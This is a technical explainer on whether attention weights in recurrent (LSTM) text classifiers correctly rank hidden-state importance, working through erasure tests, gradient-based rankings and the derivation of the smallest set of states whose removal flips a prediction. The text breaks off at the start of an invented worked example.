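# Do attention weights correctly rank the importance of hidden states in recurrent networks?

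## Recurrent classifiers with attention, and the claim under test

A recurrent text classifier with attention is a neural network that reads a text word by word, computes a hidden state at each position, and predicts a label, such as positive or negative, from a weighted sum of those states. People commonly read these attention weights as a ranking of how much each state mattered to the prediction. In ordinary classifiers built on long short-term memory (LSTM), the recurrent network researchers have studied most closely on this question, the ranking carries some information but often misses the states that decide the prediction. How badly it misses depends on the task and the training.

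Most of the experiments behind that answer date from 2019 to 2022. Large language models use transformers, which have many attention layers and no recurrence, but people still use LSTMs with attention and interpret their weights. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) presents the weights as a way to see which words the model emphasizes. Its examples show heavy weights on "stunning", "smooth" and "love" in a positive review and on "terrible", "crashes" and "boring" in a negative one. The stakes are higher in medicine. *Time-Aware and Power-Law Retention Gating Mechanisms in LSTMs*, a survey of networks for irregularly timed sensor data, singles out an attention-based LSTM as suited to forecasting septic shock, on the grounds that its weights (attention multiplied by a factor that fades with time) show clinicians "exactly which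 past events and time intervals drove each prediction".

### One review, step by step

For example, a trained model might label the four-word film review "not a dull moment" as positive. The model first looks up a vector for each word, a list of perhaps 300 numbers adjusted during training. These vectors don't depend on context, so "dull" gets the same one here as in "a dull film".

The LSTM then moves through the word vectors in order. At each position it updates an internal memory and puts out a hidden state, which is another vector. Three gates control the update. A gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply some other quantity, and, as *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains, that multiplication is where the name comes from: at 1 everything passes, at 0 nothing does. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory survives,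 the input gate $i_t$ how much new material enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the memory shows in the hidden state. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, give the standard equations, which look like this with $m_t$ for the memory:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

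$$\tilde{m}_t = \tanh(W_m x_t + U_m h_{t-1} + b_m)$$

$$m_t = f_t \odot m_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{m}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(m_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the word vector, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the $W$, $U$ and $b$ terms are learned parameters.

The previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ appears in all three gates and in the candidate memory $\tilde{m}_t$, and the old memory feeds directly into the new one. The state at "dull" can therefore still carry information about "not". Most of the models in this debate are also bidirectional (BiLSTMs). A second LSTM reads the text from right to left, and the hidden state $h_i$ concatenates the two outputs for position $i$, so the state at "dull" also takes in "moment". *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014)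 described such states as containing information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the words around position $i$.

That focus is only a tendency. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that a classifier is trained only to predict the right label, so training gives it no incentive to keep each word's identity in the matching state. They add that the LSTM tends to forget, since its gates will not always stay fully open. The state at "moment" might hold very little information about that word and much more about the review being favorable, and neighboring states may become similar.

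Next comes attention. Bahdanau and his co-authors devised the additive form for translation, where the model computes a fresh set of weights for every word it produces. A classifier produces one label, so it needs only one set. Each hidden state gets a score $e_i$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$e_i = v^\top \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

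The matrix $W$ and the vectors $b$ and $v$ are learned and stay the same for every text. The softmax makes each attention weight $\alpha_i$ positive and makes the weights sum to 1. For illustration, suppose the four scores are 1.0, −1.0, 2.0 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 2.72, 0.37, 7.39 and 1.65, which add up to about 12.1. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives weights of 0.22 for "not", 0.03 for "a", 0.61 for "dull" and 0.14 for "moment".

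The context vector is the sum of the hidden states, each multiplied by its weight:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i = 0.22\,h_1 + 0.03\,h_2 + 0.61\,h_3 + 0.14\,h_4$$

A linear layer turns $c$ into one number per class, and a second softmax turns those numbers into probabilities. If the linear layer gives 1.2 for positive and −0.3 for negative, the predicted probability of a positive review is 0.82.

The parameters that produce the attention scores are separate from those of the linear layer that produces the classes. The formula for $\alpha_i$ includes neither the predicted class nor the effect of $h_i$ on its probability. Large weights will therefore correspond to large effects only if training makes them do so, which has to be tested by experiment.

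### The ranking claim

Researchers have treated attention weights as measures of importance since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights for pairs of English and French sentences and took the plots to show which source positions were more important for each translated word. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, applied the same interpretation to reviews. Their network uses gated recurrent units (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and applies attention first to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences of the document. They argued that the weights give insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision. They supported this with colored examples and one systematic pattern in Yelp reviews, where the weights on "good" shifted upward as the rating rose and those on "bad" shifted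 downward.

In the same paper, Yang and colleagues also trained a version that averages the states, giving them all equal weight. Across six datasets, it was only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points less accurate than the version with attention. This suggests that the network with attention may not rely much on its ranking of the states.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, put the common reading into a form that an experiment can contradict. If $\alpha_i$ exceeds $\alpha_j$, then state $i$ mattered more to the model's output than state $j$. (Readers who go to the original should know that Serrano and Smith, like Yang and colleagues, use "context vector" for the learned vector $v$ and not for the weighted sum.)

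According to the claim, the state at "dull" in "not a dull moment" mattered most, followed by the states at "not", "moment" and "a", which gives an order for all six pairs of states. The claim concerns only order, so weights of 0.61 and 0.22 need not mean that one state mattered nearly three times as much as the other. The claim also applies when the prediction is wrong, because it is about which states influenced the model's output, and these can be identified for incorrect predictions too.

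The claim also excludes everything that happens before the attention layer. Serrano and Smith chose this limit deliberately, calling it "the lowest standard of interpretability that attention might be expected to meet". They test the claim by erasure, which removes chosen states from the weighted sum and leaves the rest of the trained model unchanged.

Two stronger claims are often made alongside this one. The first is that attention ranks the input words. As Tutek and Šnajder spell out, this assumes that the weight at position $i$ faithfully measures the importance of word $i$ to the decision. For that to hold, the ranking claim must be true and state $i$ must also stand for word $i$. Suppose the state at "dull" mattered most in the example. The word "dull" would still not explain the positive prediction, because on its own it suggests a bad review. The state supports a positive prediction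 only if it has absorbed "not". Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue more generally, in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, that attention weights describe one point in the computation, and that by then the states may already have mixed in information from other words. They argue that someone who wants to know how much each word matters should use a method that follows the whole path from word vectors to output.

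The other stronger claim is that a heatmap, the text with each word shaded by its weight, is a complete explanation. Even a perfect ranking would fall short of that. A heatmap of the example would shade "dull" darkest and "not" next, but it couldn't show that "not" reverses "dull". Bastings and Filippova accept a collection of per-word scores as an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". Serrano and Smith also treat fully explaining a decision as a higher bar for attention than the one they test.

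The weak claim is therefore worth testing first. The usual argument for the word ranking fails if this claim is false, but confirming it would not settle either stronger claim.

### Faithful and plausible

Much of the disagreement about attention comes from confusing two qualities of an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. The ranking claim is about faithfulness, but the shaded game reviews are evidence of plausibility.

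Jacovi and Goldberg worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't help, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model well enough not to need one. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because the type of highlight would show whether the answer was correct, even though the highlights would not explain how the model reached it.

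Even specialists can easily confuse faithfulness with plausibility. To define faithfulness more precisely, Tutek and Šnajder suppose an oracle that sorts words into relevant and irrelevant as a human reader would, and they count attention as faithful when most of it falls on the relevant words. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, this is plausibility. The criterion is also unreliable when the model is wrong, which is often when someone wants an explanation. On the Steam reviews, the classifier's precision for the negative class was 0.49, so about half of the reviews it labeled negative were positive. A heatmap highlighting the words a sensible reader would choose might be a poor guide to why the model got those reviews wrong.

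*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review for clinicians, makes a similar slip. It warns that attention weights are not importance scores and that the clinical AI literature commonly confuses the two. It then credits attention with "genuine interpretability" because, in one model, slow brain waves received more weight when the predicted anesthesia was deeper, as expected from known physiology. This agreement is reassuring about the model's output, but it again shows only that the weights are plausible.

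Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, because a counterexample to strict faithfulness can always be found. A method might be faithful enough for one task and not for another. Mohankumar and colleagues found this kind of variation in ordinary LSTMs. On several datasets, states that attention ranked low significantly affected the decision. In question answering, however, the top-ranked states were usually at the answer itself, and the ranking worked.

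Attention weights are not reliably plausible either. In the same ordinary LSTMs, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens in Yelp reviews but drew 28.6% of the attention. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025; first published at a conference in 2021) tests attention more directly against human judgment. Its model uses two BiLSTM encoders with shared parameters to read a pair of sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Attention compares each hidden state of one sentence with the final state of the other, using a dot product instead of the additive formula. For pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, the study compares the weights with the words that human annotators highlighted as the reason, roughly 18% of all words.

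The match was loose, and much of the attention fell on determiners, punctuation and other words that annotators mostly did not highlight. For comparison, the authors built a simple map that needs no trained classifier. It leaves out stop words and scores each remaining word by how similar its vector is to the vectors of words in the other sentence. This map correlated moderately with the human highlights, at 0.52. The authors then used the map to divide words into relevant and irrelevant, with cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.9, and measured how often the human highlights and the attention weights each scored a relevant word above an irrelevant one. The human highlights reached 0.63 to 0.65 and the attention weights 0.52 to 0.57, where chance is 0.5.

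None of this counts against the ranking claim. The forward and backward halves of a BiLSTM can store a summary of the sentence in the hidden state at a full stop, and a heavy weight there would then be faithful, even if it looks odd. Nguyen and colleagues also note that words about animals and the outdoors are much more frequent in the "implies" pairs in their data, so a simple model can predict the label well from the second sentence alone. A faithful heatmap of a classifier that relies on this shortcut should look wrong to anyone who does not know about the bias.

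## Erasing hidden states in ranked order: the procedure

If attention ranks the hidden states correctly, the model's decision should depend most on the top-ranked states, and removing a few of them should change it. In their main test, Serrano and Smith erase states one at a time, starting from the highest attention weight, until the model picks a different class, and they count the states erased. A small count means that the decisive states were near the top of the ranking. A large count could mean either that the decisive states were further down or that no small group of states determined the decision, so they also erase the same states in other orders.

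Testing importance by erasure predates the debate about attention. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased word-vector dimensions, hidden units and whole words to see how a network's decisions changed. They also used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to find the smallest set of words whose removal flips a decision. Dong Nguyen's 2018 work on explanations for text classifiers is closer to the present test because it used such sets of words to compare different rankings of the input.

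### The steps

The test needs a trained model and a set of test texts. It doesn't need the correct labels, and it never retrains the model.

1. Run the model on a text. Store the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the attention weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ and the predicted class. Skip the text if it has only one hidden state.
2. List the states from most to least important according to the ranking under test. For the attention ranking, sort them by attention weight. Keep this order until the end.
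3. Set the attention weight of the next state on the list to zero.
4. Divide the remaining weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Compute a new context vector from the stored hidden states and pass it through the linear layer and the softmax. If no state is left, use a vector of zeros as the context vector.
6. If the predicted class is the same as before and some states remain, return to step 3.
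7. If the class has changed, stop and record the fraction removed, which is the number of erased states divided by $n$. If the class is still the same after the vector of zeros, set the text aside.
8. Do this for every test text and every ranking, and plot the distribution of the fractions for each ranking.

In symbols, if $E$ is the set of states erased so far, the context vector in step 5 is

$$c_E = \frac{\sum_{i \notin E} \alpha_i h_i}{\sum_{i \notin E} \alpha_i}$$

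The review "not a dull moment" has attention weights of 0.22, 0.03, 0.61 and 0.14. The procedure first erases the hidden state at "dull", which has the largest weight. The other three weights sum to 0.39, so dividing by that sum gives 0.56 for "not", 0.08 for "a" and 0.36 for "moment". If the model now labels the review negative, the fraction removed is 1/4. Otherwise, the procedure erases the state at "not" next, and the weights on "a" and "moment" become 0.18 and 0.82. If the label changes at that point, the fraction is 1/2.

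Each step recomputes only the weighted sum and the layers after it, so the test takes little compute even for long texts. Setting every erased state's score to minus infinity and rerunning the attention softmax is mathematically the same as dividing the remaining weights by their sum. It is safer late in the erasure of a long text, when the remaining weights may be so small that the division magnifies rounding errors.

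Any change in the predicted class counts as a flip and ends the test. On a five-star scale, a move from four stars to five counts the same as a move from four to one. Serrano and Smith tested only text classification because its predictions are harder to flip. In translation or language modeling, the model chooses among thousands of words, so almost any disturbance might change its top choice, and a flip would be weak evidence that the erased states were important.

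They also recorded the share of the original attention that the erased states had held. This can differ widely from the fraction of states erased. In the example, erasing "dull" removes a quarter of the states but 61% of the attention.

### Why the test leaves the words in place

A more obvious experiment is to delete words from the text. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) does this with rankings built from attention weights and their gradients, because it treats each score as the input word's. Deleting words therefore tests the stronger claim that attention ranks the importance of words, not just hidden states.

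Deleting a word from the input also changes much more than one hidden state. Without "dull", the example becomes "not a moment". A BiLSTM would compute new hidden states for all three remaining words, and the attention layer would give them new weights. If the prediction changed, the cause could be the missing word, the altered states or the altered weights. Erasure at the attention layer leaves the states at "not", "a" and "moment" unchanged. Serrano and Smith chose this method to separate the attention layer from the network before it.

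After this kind of erasure, the state at "moment" can still contain information about "dull". This would be a serious flaw in a test of word importance, but not in a test of state importance, because if another state can supply the same information, the model did not depend on the erased state alone.

Deletion is also slower, because the network has to process the shortened text again after each removal. *Enjoy the Salience* (2021), which applies word deletion to transformers, saves time by checking for a flip only at every 5% of the text's length. In a 200-word text, that is every ten words, so its fractions are coarser than those from erasing one state at a time.

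Some of the models Serrano and Smith tested have two attention layers, like Yang and colleagues' network, and in these they erased hidden states only at the last layer. Each state erased there represents a whole sentence, and a text may have fewer than ten sentences. Mohankumar and colleagues used some tasks with two texts, such as a passage and a question about it. In these tasks, the attention weights cover only the passage. The question's final state helps determine those weights but is not a candidate for erasure.

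### Why the remaining weights must sum to 1

Without the division in step 4, the context vector would shrink as more hidden states were erased. Once "dull" was erased, the weights in the example would sum to 0.39, and near the end of a long text they might sum to 0.01. During training, the model only received context vectors whose weights summed to 1. Serrano and Smith rescale the weights because predictions from an artificially small vector might not reflect the model's normal behavior.

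The linear layer makes the problem concrete. Its output for class $y$ is usually $w_y \cdot c + b_y$, where the vector $w_y$ and the constant $b_y$ are learned. Let $S$ be the sum of the weights that remain. Without rescaling, the output after an erasure would be

$$S\,(w_y \cdot c_E) + b_y$$

As $S$ approaches zero, the model's prediction moves toward the class with the largest constant, regardless of which states remain. Without rescaling, some flips would therefore come from the loss of total attention weight. Rescaling keeps the factor in front at 1, so any flip must come from the difference between the erased states and the remaining ones.

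If the layer has no constants, $S$ multiplies every class's output by the same positive number. The probabilities become less extreme, but the same class has the highest probability with or without rescaling.

Mohankumar and colleagues adopted the erasure test for their LSTMs but do not mention rescaling. They write their output layer without constants, and in a model built that way, skipping the rescaling could not change any flip. But linear layers in common neural network libraries include constants by default. If the experiments used such a layer, the fractions removed could depend on whether the program rescaled, so anyone comparing their numbers with Serrano and Smith's would need to check the published code first.

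### Texts that run out of states

When only one state is left, rescaling gives it a weight of 1, however small its original weight. Erasing that state too leaves nothing to rescale, so Serrano and Smith substitute a vector of zeros, which they describe as an arbitrary choice. The linear layer's output for each class is then just that class's constant $b_y$, so the model always predicts the class with the largest constant.

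Suppose this class is "positive". A review still classified as negative before the last erasure flips at that step and gets a fraction removed of 1, but one still classified as positive can't flip. Serrano and Smith exclude texts whose decision never changes, since there is no first flip to record. The excluded texts are those whose decisions are hardest to change, and they all come from one predicted class, so a careful report of the test should give the number of texts it dropped.

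When the test compares several rankings, the prediction for a positive review might flip halfway through one order and never flip in another. Serrano and Smith don't say how they treat such a text, and Mohankumar and colleagues don't describe their exclusions. Dropping the text from one ranking's results but not the other's would mean comparing different sets of texts, so it would be better to keep it in both and report the failure to flip separately. A model without constants needs its own rule, because a vector of zeros gives all classes the same probability and the predicted class then depends on how the program breaks ties.

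Serrano and Smith leave out texts with a single hidden state, because these have only one possible order and every ranking gets the same result. This mainly affects models that attend over sentences, where a one-sentence review has just one state.

### The rankings to compare

Ideally, an experimenter would find the smallest flipping set for each text and check whether erasing in attention order takes more erasures than that. But a text with $n$ hidden states has $2^n - 1$ sets to try, which is 15 for the four-word review and more than $10^{30}$ for a 100-word text. Serrano and Smith therefore compare attention with three rankings that are easy to compute.

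A random ranking of the hidden states is noisy for any single text, but the test sets contain between 13,548 and 650,000 texts, which is plenty for a stable distribution.

The gradient ranking uses the model's own sensitivity. A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Here the first quantity is a decision function, which Serrano and Smith define on the vector $x$ of the linear layer's outputs:

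$$d(x) = \frac{\exp(\max_y x_y)}{\sum_y \exp(x_y)}$$

This is the probability of the predicted class. Their datasets have five or ten classes, and a probability takes all of them into account. If a state raises the output of every class by the same amount, it doesn't affect the decision, and $d$ correctly stays the same.

The gradient for state $i$ is $g_i = \partial d / \partial \alpha_i$. It treats $\alpha_i$ as a number that can move by itself while the other weights and all the hidden states stay fixed. Standard software obtains the gradients for all $n$ states in one backward pass. For the linear classifier they come to

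$$g_i = p_{\hat y} \sum_{y} p_y \,(w_{\hat y} - w_y) \cdot h_i$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $p_y$ is the original probability of class $y$. A state has a positive gradient if more attention to it would make the predicted class more probable, and a negative one if more attention would make that class less probable. The gradient ranking runs from the largest value to the smallest, so states that oppose the prediction come last. An attention weight can't make this distinction, because it is never negative.

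The attention weight of state $i$ affects $g_i$ only through the probabilities, which are the same for every state in the text. A state with hardly any attention can therefore come first in the gradient ranking, even though erasing it would barely change the context vector. The product ranking corrects for this by ordering states by $\alpha_i g_i$, so a state needs both a high weight and a high gradient to rank near the top. If the gradient stayed constant while the weight fell to zero, the predicted class would lose exactly $\alpha_i g_i$ of its probability before rescaling.

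Here is how the three might look for the example, with invented gradients.

| State at | Attention weight | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.22 | −0.37 | −0.08 |
| "a" | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| "dull" | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "moment" | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The attention ranking puts "not" second. The other two rankings put it last because, in this example, the state at "not" favors a negative label. The gradient ranking starts with "moment", which has a slightly higher gradient than "dull", but the product ranking starts with "dull" because the model gives it over four times as much attention.

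Both gradient-based rankings use the gradients from the original prediction. These gradients become outdated as erasures change the probabilities, but recomputing them after every step would be a different method and require more computation. The attention ranking doesn't have this problem because dividing all the remaining weights by the same sum never changes their order.

### What a comparison can establish

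Beating the random ranking shows that attention weights carry some information about which states matter, but this is a weak test. A ranking could put two decisive states anywhere in the top half of its order for a long text and still do better than chance.

The result is more informative when another ranking flips the decision with fewer erasures than the attention ranking. Suppose the attention ranking needs 40 erasures and a gradient ranking needs 12. Then erasing 12 states was enough, and the attention ranking did not put those 12 first. This conclusion doesn't depend on gradients being a good measure of importance, because the 12 erasures did flip the decision. A random order that happened to flip it in 12 erasures would show the same thing for that text.

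If attention flips the decision first, that does not prove its ranking is correct, because a still smaller set may exist that none of the rankings found. Serrano and Smith therefore treat the gradient and product rankings as alternatives, not as the standard for a correct ranking. The gradient ranking can itself do worse than attention. In the example, it begins with "moment", so if erasing "dull" alone flips the label and erasing "moment" alone does not, the gradient ranking needs at least two erasures where attention needs one.

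If erasing the top-ranked state alone flips the decision, that state is a smallest set whose erasure can flip the decision for that text, because no such set can have fewer than one state.

The argument applies to each text separately, so the distributions are not quite enough. Two rankings could have the same median fraction while each beat the other on half the texts. Serrano and Smith show box plots, in which the box spans the middle half of the texts, and also count the texts on which the gradient ranking flipped the decision before attention did, and the reverse.

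Mohankumar and colleagues compare the attention ranking only with random order. This comparison can show whether the attention ranking is informative, but it doesn't include a rival ranking designed to change the decision by erasing fewer states. They base their main conclusion on the fraction of states that must be erased before the decision changes. They argue that if this fraction includes most of the states, then states low in the ranking play a significant part in the decision.

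Having to erase a large fraction of the hidden states doesn't by itself mean that the order is wrong. A long, repetitive review might give the model the same evidence at dozens of positions, and then even the best ranking would need many erasures. But a large fraction does rule out a short explanation. Serrano and Smith point out that when a model attends over hundreds of words, a reader can't take in a list of hundreds of jointly necessary states, even if no shorter list exists.

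### A simpler test with one state at a time

Before erasing whole lists, Serrano and Smith compared the state with the highest attention weight, $i^*$, with a different state $r$ chosen at random from the same text. They erased $i^*$ alone, rescaled the remaining weights, and recorded the output. Then they restored the original weights and did the same with $r$. If attention identifies the most important state, erasing $i^*$ should change the output more.

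They measure the effect in two ways. One is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For the original class probabilities $p$ and the probabilities $q$ after an erasure, the standard definition is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y p_y \log\frac{p_y}{m_y} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y q_y \log\frac{q_y}{m_y}, \qquad m_y = \frac{p_y + q_y}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms it reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when they have no class in common. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two effects:

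$$\Delta \mathrm{JS} = \mathrm{JS}(p, q_{\{i^*\}}) - \mathrm{JS}(p, q_{\{r\}})$$

In the example, the original probability of "positive" is 0.82. Suppose it falls to 0.41 when "dull" is erased and to 0.78 when "moment", the randomly chosen state, is erased. The divergences are 0.092 and 0.001, so $\Delta\mathrm{JS}$ is 0.091. Erasing the top state had by far the larger effect.

A negative $\Delta\mathrm{JS}$ means the random state mattered more. How strongly this counts as evidence against attention's ranking depends on the gap between the two weights. If the weights were 0.21 and 0.20, they rated the two states as nearly equal, and a slightly negative $\Delta\mathrm{JS}$ would not be surprising. Serrano and Smith therefore plot $\Delta\mathrm{JS}$ against the difference in attention weight, and sort the negative cases by the size of that difference.

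The divergence measures how much the output distribution changes, regardless of whether the predicted class becomes more or less likely. If erasing the hidden state for "not" raised the probability of "positive" from 0.82 to 0.93, that would count as an effect, even though the state had been lowering the probability of the predicted class. The divergence also includes shifts in probability between two classes that the model would not have predicted either way.

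The second measure is the decision flip, which counts either kind of change only if it alters the top class. Each text falls into one of four groups, according to whether erasing $i^*$ flips the decision and whether erasing $r$ does. Texts where both erasures flip it, or neither does, don't show which state mattered more. The relevant groups are the texts where only erasing $i^*$ flips the decision and those where only erasing $r$ does. If attention ranks importance correctly, the first group should be much larger and the second close to empty.

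For many texts, neither erasure changes the model's decision, so the comparison is uninformative. Serrano and Smith suggest that this happens partly because the evidence is spread out. A question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any one of which may be enough for the model to choose the right category. Erasing one state at a time can't show whether attention weights are high for all of those sentences, so Serrano and Smith introduced the ranked test to cover such cases.

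## What decides when the prediction flips: the mathematics and a worked example

Serrano and Smith's classifiers pass the context vector straight to a linear layer, so the best order for erasing hidden states can be derived from the equations. This takes one small calculation per state and rival class, followed by sorting. Serrano and Smith considered it impractical to search for the best ranking, so they compared attention with other imperfect rankings.

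### The lead as a weighted average

A decision flips when a rival class overtakes the predicted class. The quantity to follow is therefore the predicted class's lead, meaning its output from the linear layer minus the rival's output. For "not a dull moment", the layer gives 1.2 for positive and −0.3 for negative, so the lead is 1.5. With $\hat y$ for the predicted class, $r$ for the rival and $z$ for the lead,

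$$z = (w_{\hat y} - w_r) \cdot c + b_{\hat y} - b_r$$

The context vector $c$ is the sum of the hidden states multiplied by their attention weights. Since the weights sum to 1, multiplying the constants by that sum changes nothing, and they can move inside it:

$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i, \qquad s_i = (w_{\hat y} - w_r) \cdot h_i + b_{\hat y} - b_r$$

The state margin $s_i$ is the lead that the predicted class would have over the rival if all the attention were on state $i$. A negative margin means that the state favors the rival. Tutek and Šnajder give this decomposition for LSTMs with two classes, and Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, give a version without constants.

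In the example, suppose the state margins are −2.5 for "not", 0.5 for "a", 2.7 for "dull" and 2.8 for "moment". Then

$$z = 0.22(-2.5) + 0.03(0.5) + 0.61(2.7) + 0.14(2.8) \approx 1.5$$

Each term in this sum is a contribution, the attention weight multiplied by the state margin. The attention ranking uses only the weights. It would order the contributions correctly if the margins were all equal and positive, or if larger weights reliably came with larger margins, but the equations guarantee neither.

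In a model with nearly equal attention weights, the hidden states' contributions rank in almost the same order as their margins, and the attention ranking gives very little information about that order. Sun and Lu trained LSTM classifiers whose attention scores they divided by a fixed number before the softmax. Dividing by 10,000 makes the weights almost equal, so the model practically averages its hidden states. Accuracy was 81.4% on short film-review sentences and 88.4% on longer film reviews, compared with 81.7% and 87.8% when they divided by 10.

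### What a single erasure does

Erasing state $i$ removes its contribution from the sum, and rescaling divides what is left by $1 - \alpha_i$. The new lead is $(z - \alpha_i s_i)/(1 - \alpha_i)$. Subtracting the old lead gives the change:

$$\Delta z = \frac{\alpha_i\,(z - s_i)}{1 - \alpha_i}$$

The attention weight determines how strongly erasing a state affects the lead, but the difference between $z$ and $s_i$ determines the direction, and if that difference is zero, the erasure has no effect. If a state holds 40% of the attention and its margin is 0.1 below the lead, erasing it raises the lead by only 0.07. Erasing a state with a margin above the lead lowers the lead, because the state was raising the average. In the review, erasing "dull" takes the lead from 1.5 to about −0.4 and flips the label. The margin of "moment" is slightly higher, but its weight is only 0.14, so erasing it still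 leaves a lead of about 1.3.

The same difference appears in Sun and Lu's equations for training a two-class model, where training pushes a state's attention score in proportion to $\alpha_i(s_i - z)$, with the margins measured in favor of the correct class. Training therefore tends to raise the scores of states that support the correct class more than the text's average does. If all the margins are nearly equal, the push is close to zero, and training does little to rank one state above another. The push also weakens as the model becomes confident in the correct label.

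Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, found a similar term in a transformer with one attention layer. Part of the gradient of the output with respect to a token's input vector depends on how far the token's value vector (the vector that attention averages, like a hidden state here) is from the weighted average. That part disappears when the value vector equals the average.

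### The smallest flipping set

Now suppose the experimenter has erased a whole set $E$ of states. The lead over the rival is

$$z_E = \frac{\sum_{i \notin E} \alpha_i s_i}{\sum_{i \notin E} \alpha_i}$$

As long as some state remains, the denominator is positive, so it affects the size of the lead but not its sign. The rival overtakes the predicted class exactly when

$$\sum_{i \notin E} \alpha_i s_i < 0$$

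For the prediction to flip, the remaining contributions must sum to less than zero. They start at a total of $z$, and each erasure subtracts one contribution. Erasing states in descending order of contribution gets the total below zero in the fewest erasures. No other set of $k$ states has a larger combined contribution than the top $k$, so if erasing the top $k$ fails, erasing any other $k$ states fails too.

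With more than two classes, each rival class has its own margins and order. The prediction flips as soon as any rival scores higher than the predicted class, so the smallest flipping set overall is the smallest of those found for the individual rivals.

For a text with 200 hidden states and ten classes, this means sorting nine lists of 200 numbers. Serrano and Smith were right that trying every subset is "computationally prohibitive", but a linear output layer makes that search unnecessary. They could have compared the attention ranking with the smallest set that flips the prediction for the models in their study.

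Erasing states in order of how much the lead falls when each is erased alone can take more erasures to flip the decision than erasing them in order of contribution, which is weight times margin. Take four states with attention weights of 0.40, 0.40, 0.02 and 0.18 and margins of 1, 1, 10 and −1.4, which give a lead of 0.75. Erasing the state with the margin of 10 lowers the lead to 0.56, while erasing either of the states with a weight of 0.40 lowers it only to 0.58. Starting with the biggest drop therefore takes three erasures to flip the decision. The two heavy states contribute 0.40 each, against 0.20 for the state with the margin of 10, and erasing those two is enough.

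The reason is that the lead doesn't reflect all of the progress toward a flip. Erasing a state whose margin equals $z$ leaves the lead unchanged but reduces the total of the remaining contributions. The same lead then depends on less attention, so later erasures have larger effects. Erasing a state with a margin of zero raises the lead through rescaling, but the total stays the same, so a flip is no further away.

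### The same result for linear document classifiers

The argument is older than the debate about attention. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), Martens and Provost studied linear classifiers, which multiply each word's coefficient by a feature value, such as the word's frequency in the document, and add up the products. They defined an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes the class, when removing only some of them would not. One application was explaining to advertisers and publishers why a model had classified a web page as adult content. They proved that, for a linear model with two classes, removing words in order of coefficient times feature value finds an explanation of the smallest possible size.

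Erasing words leaves the constant in their classifier unchanged. The attention model spreads its constants over the states in proportion to the weights, and rescaling changes the denominator after every erasure. Neither difference affects the proof, because the sign of the lead still depends on a sum, and each erasure removes one fixed term from that sum.

Martens and Provost warn that their guarantee fails if a multiclass problem is split into several two-class models, because the final class then depends on all of them. For a linear output layer, comparing the predicted class with each rival class separately avoids this problem. The difference between any two outputs is itself linear, so the two-class proof applies to each comparison.

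Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, looked for the films that had led a logistic regression, a linear model, to classify a viewer as male. The viewer had watched 34 films, and a search through all combinations took 117 minutes to find a smallest set whose removal flipped the prediction. That set contained six films. By Martens and Provost's theorem, sorting the films and removing them one at a time from the top would have found a set of six after six checks.

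Ramon and colleagues also point out that this sorted search is essentially the procedure Dong Nguyen used in 2018 to compare explanations. The erasure test applies the same procedure to hidden states. It finds the smallest set whose removal flips the prediction when it follows the contribution order for each rival, and any other order gives an upper limit on the size of that set.

Lopardo and colleagues derived a quantity close to the contribution by analyzing LIME, a method that replaces random words in a text, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. For their one-layer transformer and long texts, LIME's score for a word approximately equals a constant times the word's attention weight times the linear layer's output for its value vector, minus the same product for the replacement token. They note that if the linear layer maps a token's value vector to zero, the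 token's attention weight has no influence "whatever its value".

### Example A: a heavy weight on a state that hardly matters

Consider a model with two classes and no constants in its output layer, and a text with five hidden states. The numbers are invented.

| State | Attention weight | State margin | Contribution | Lead if erased alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.61 |
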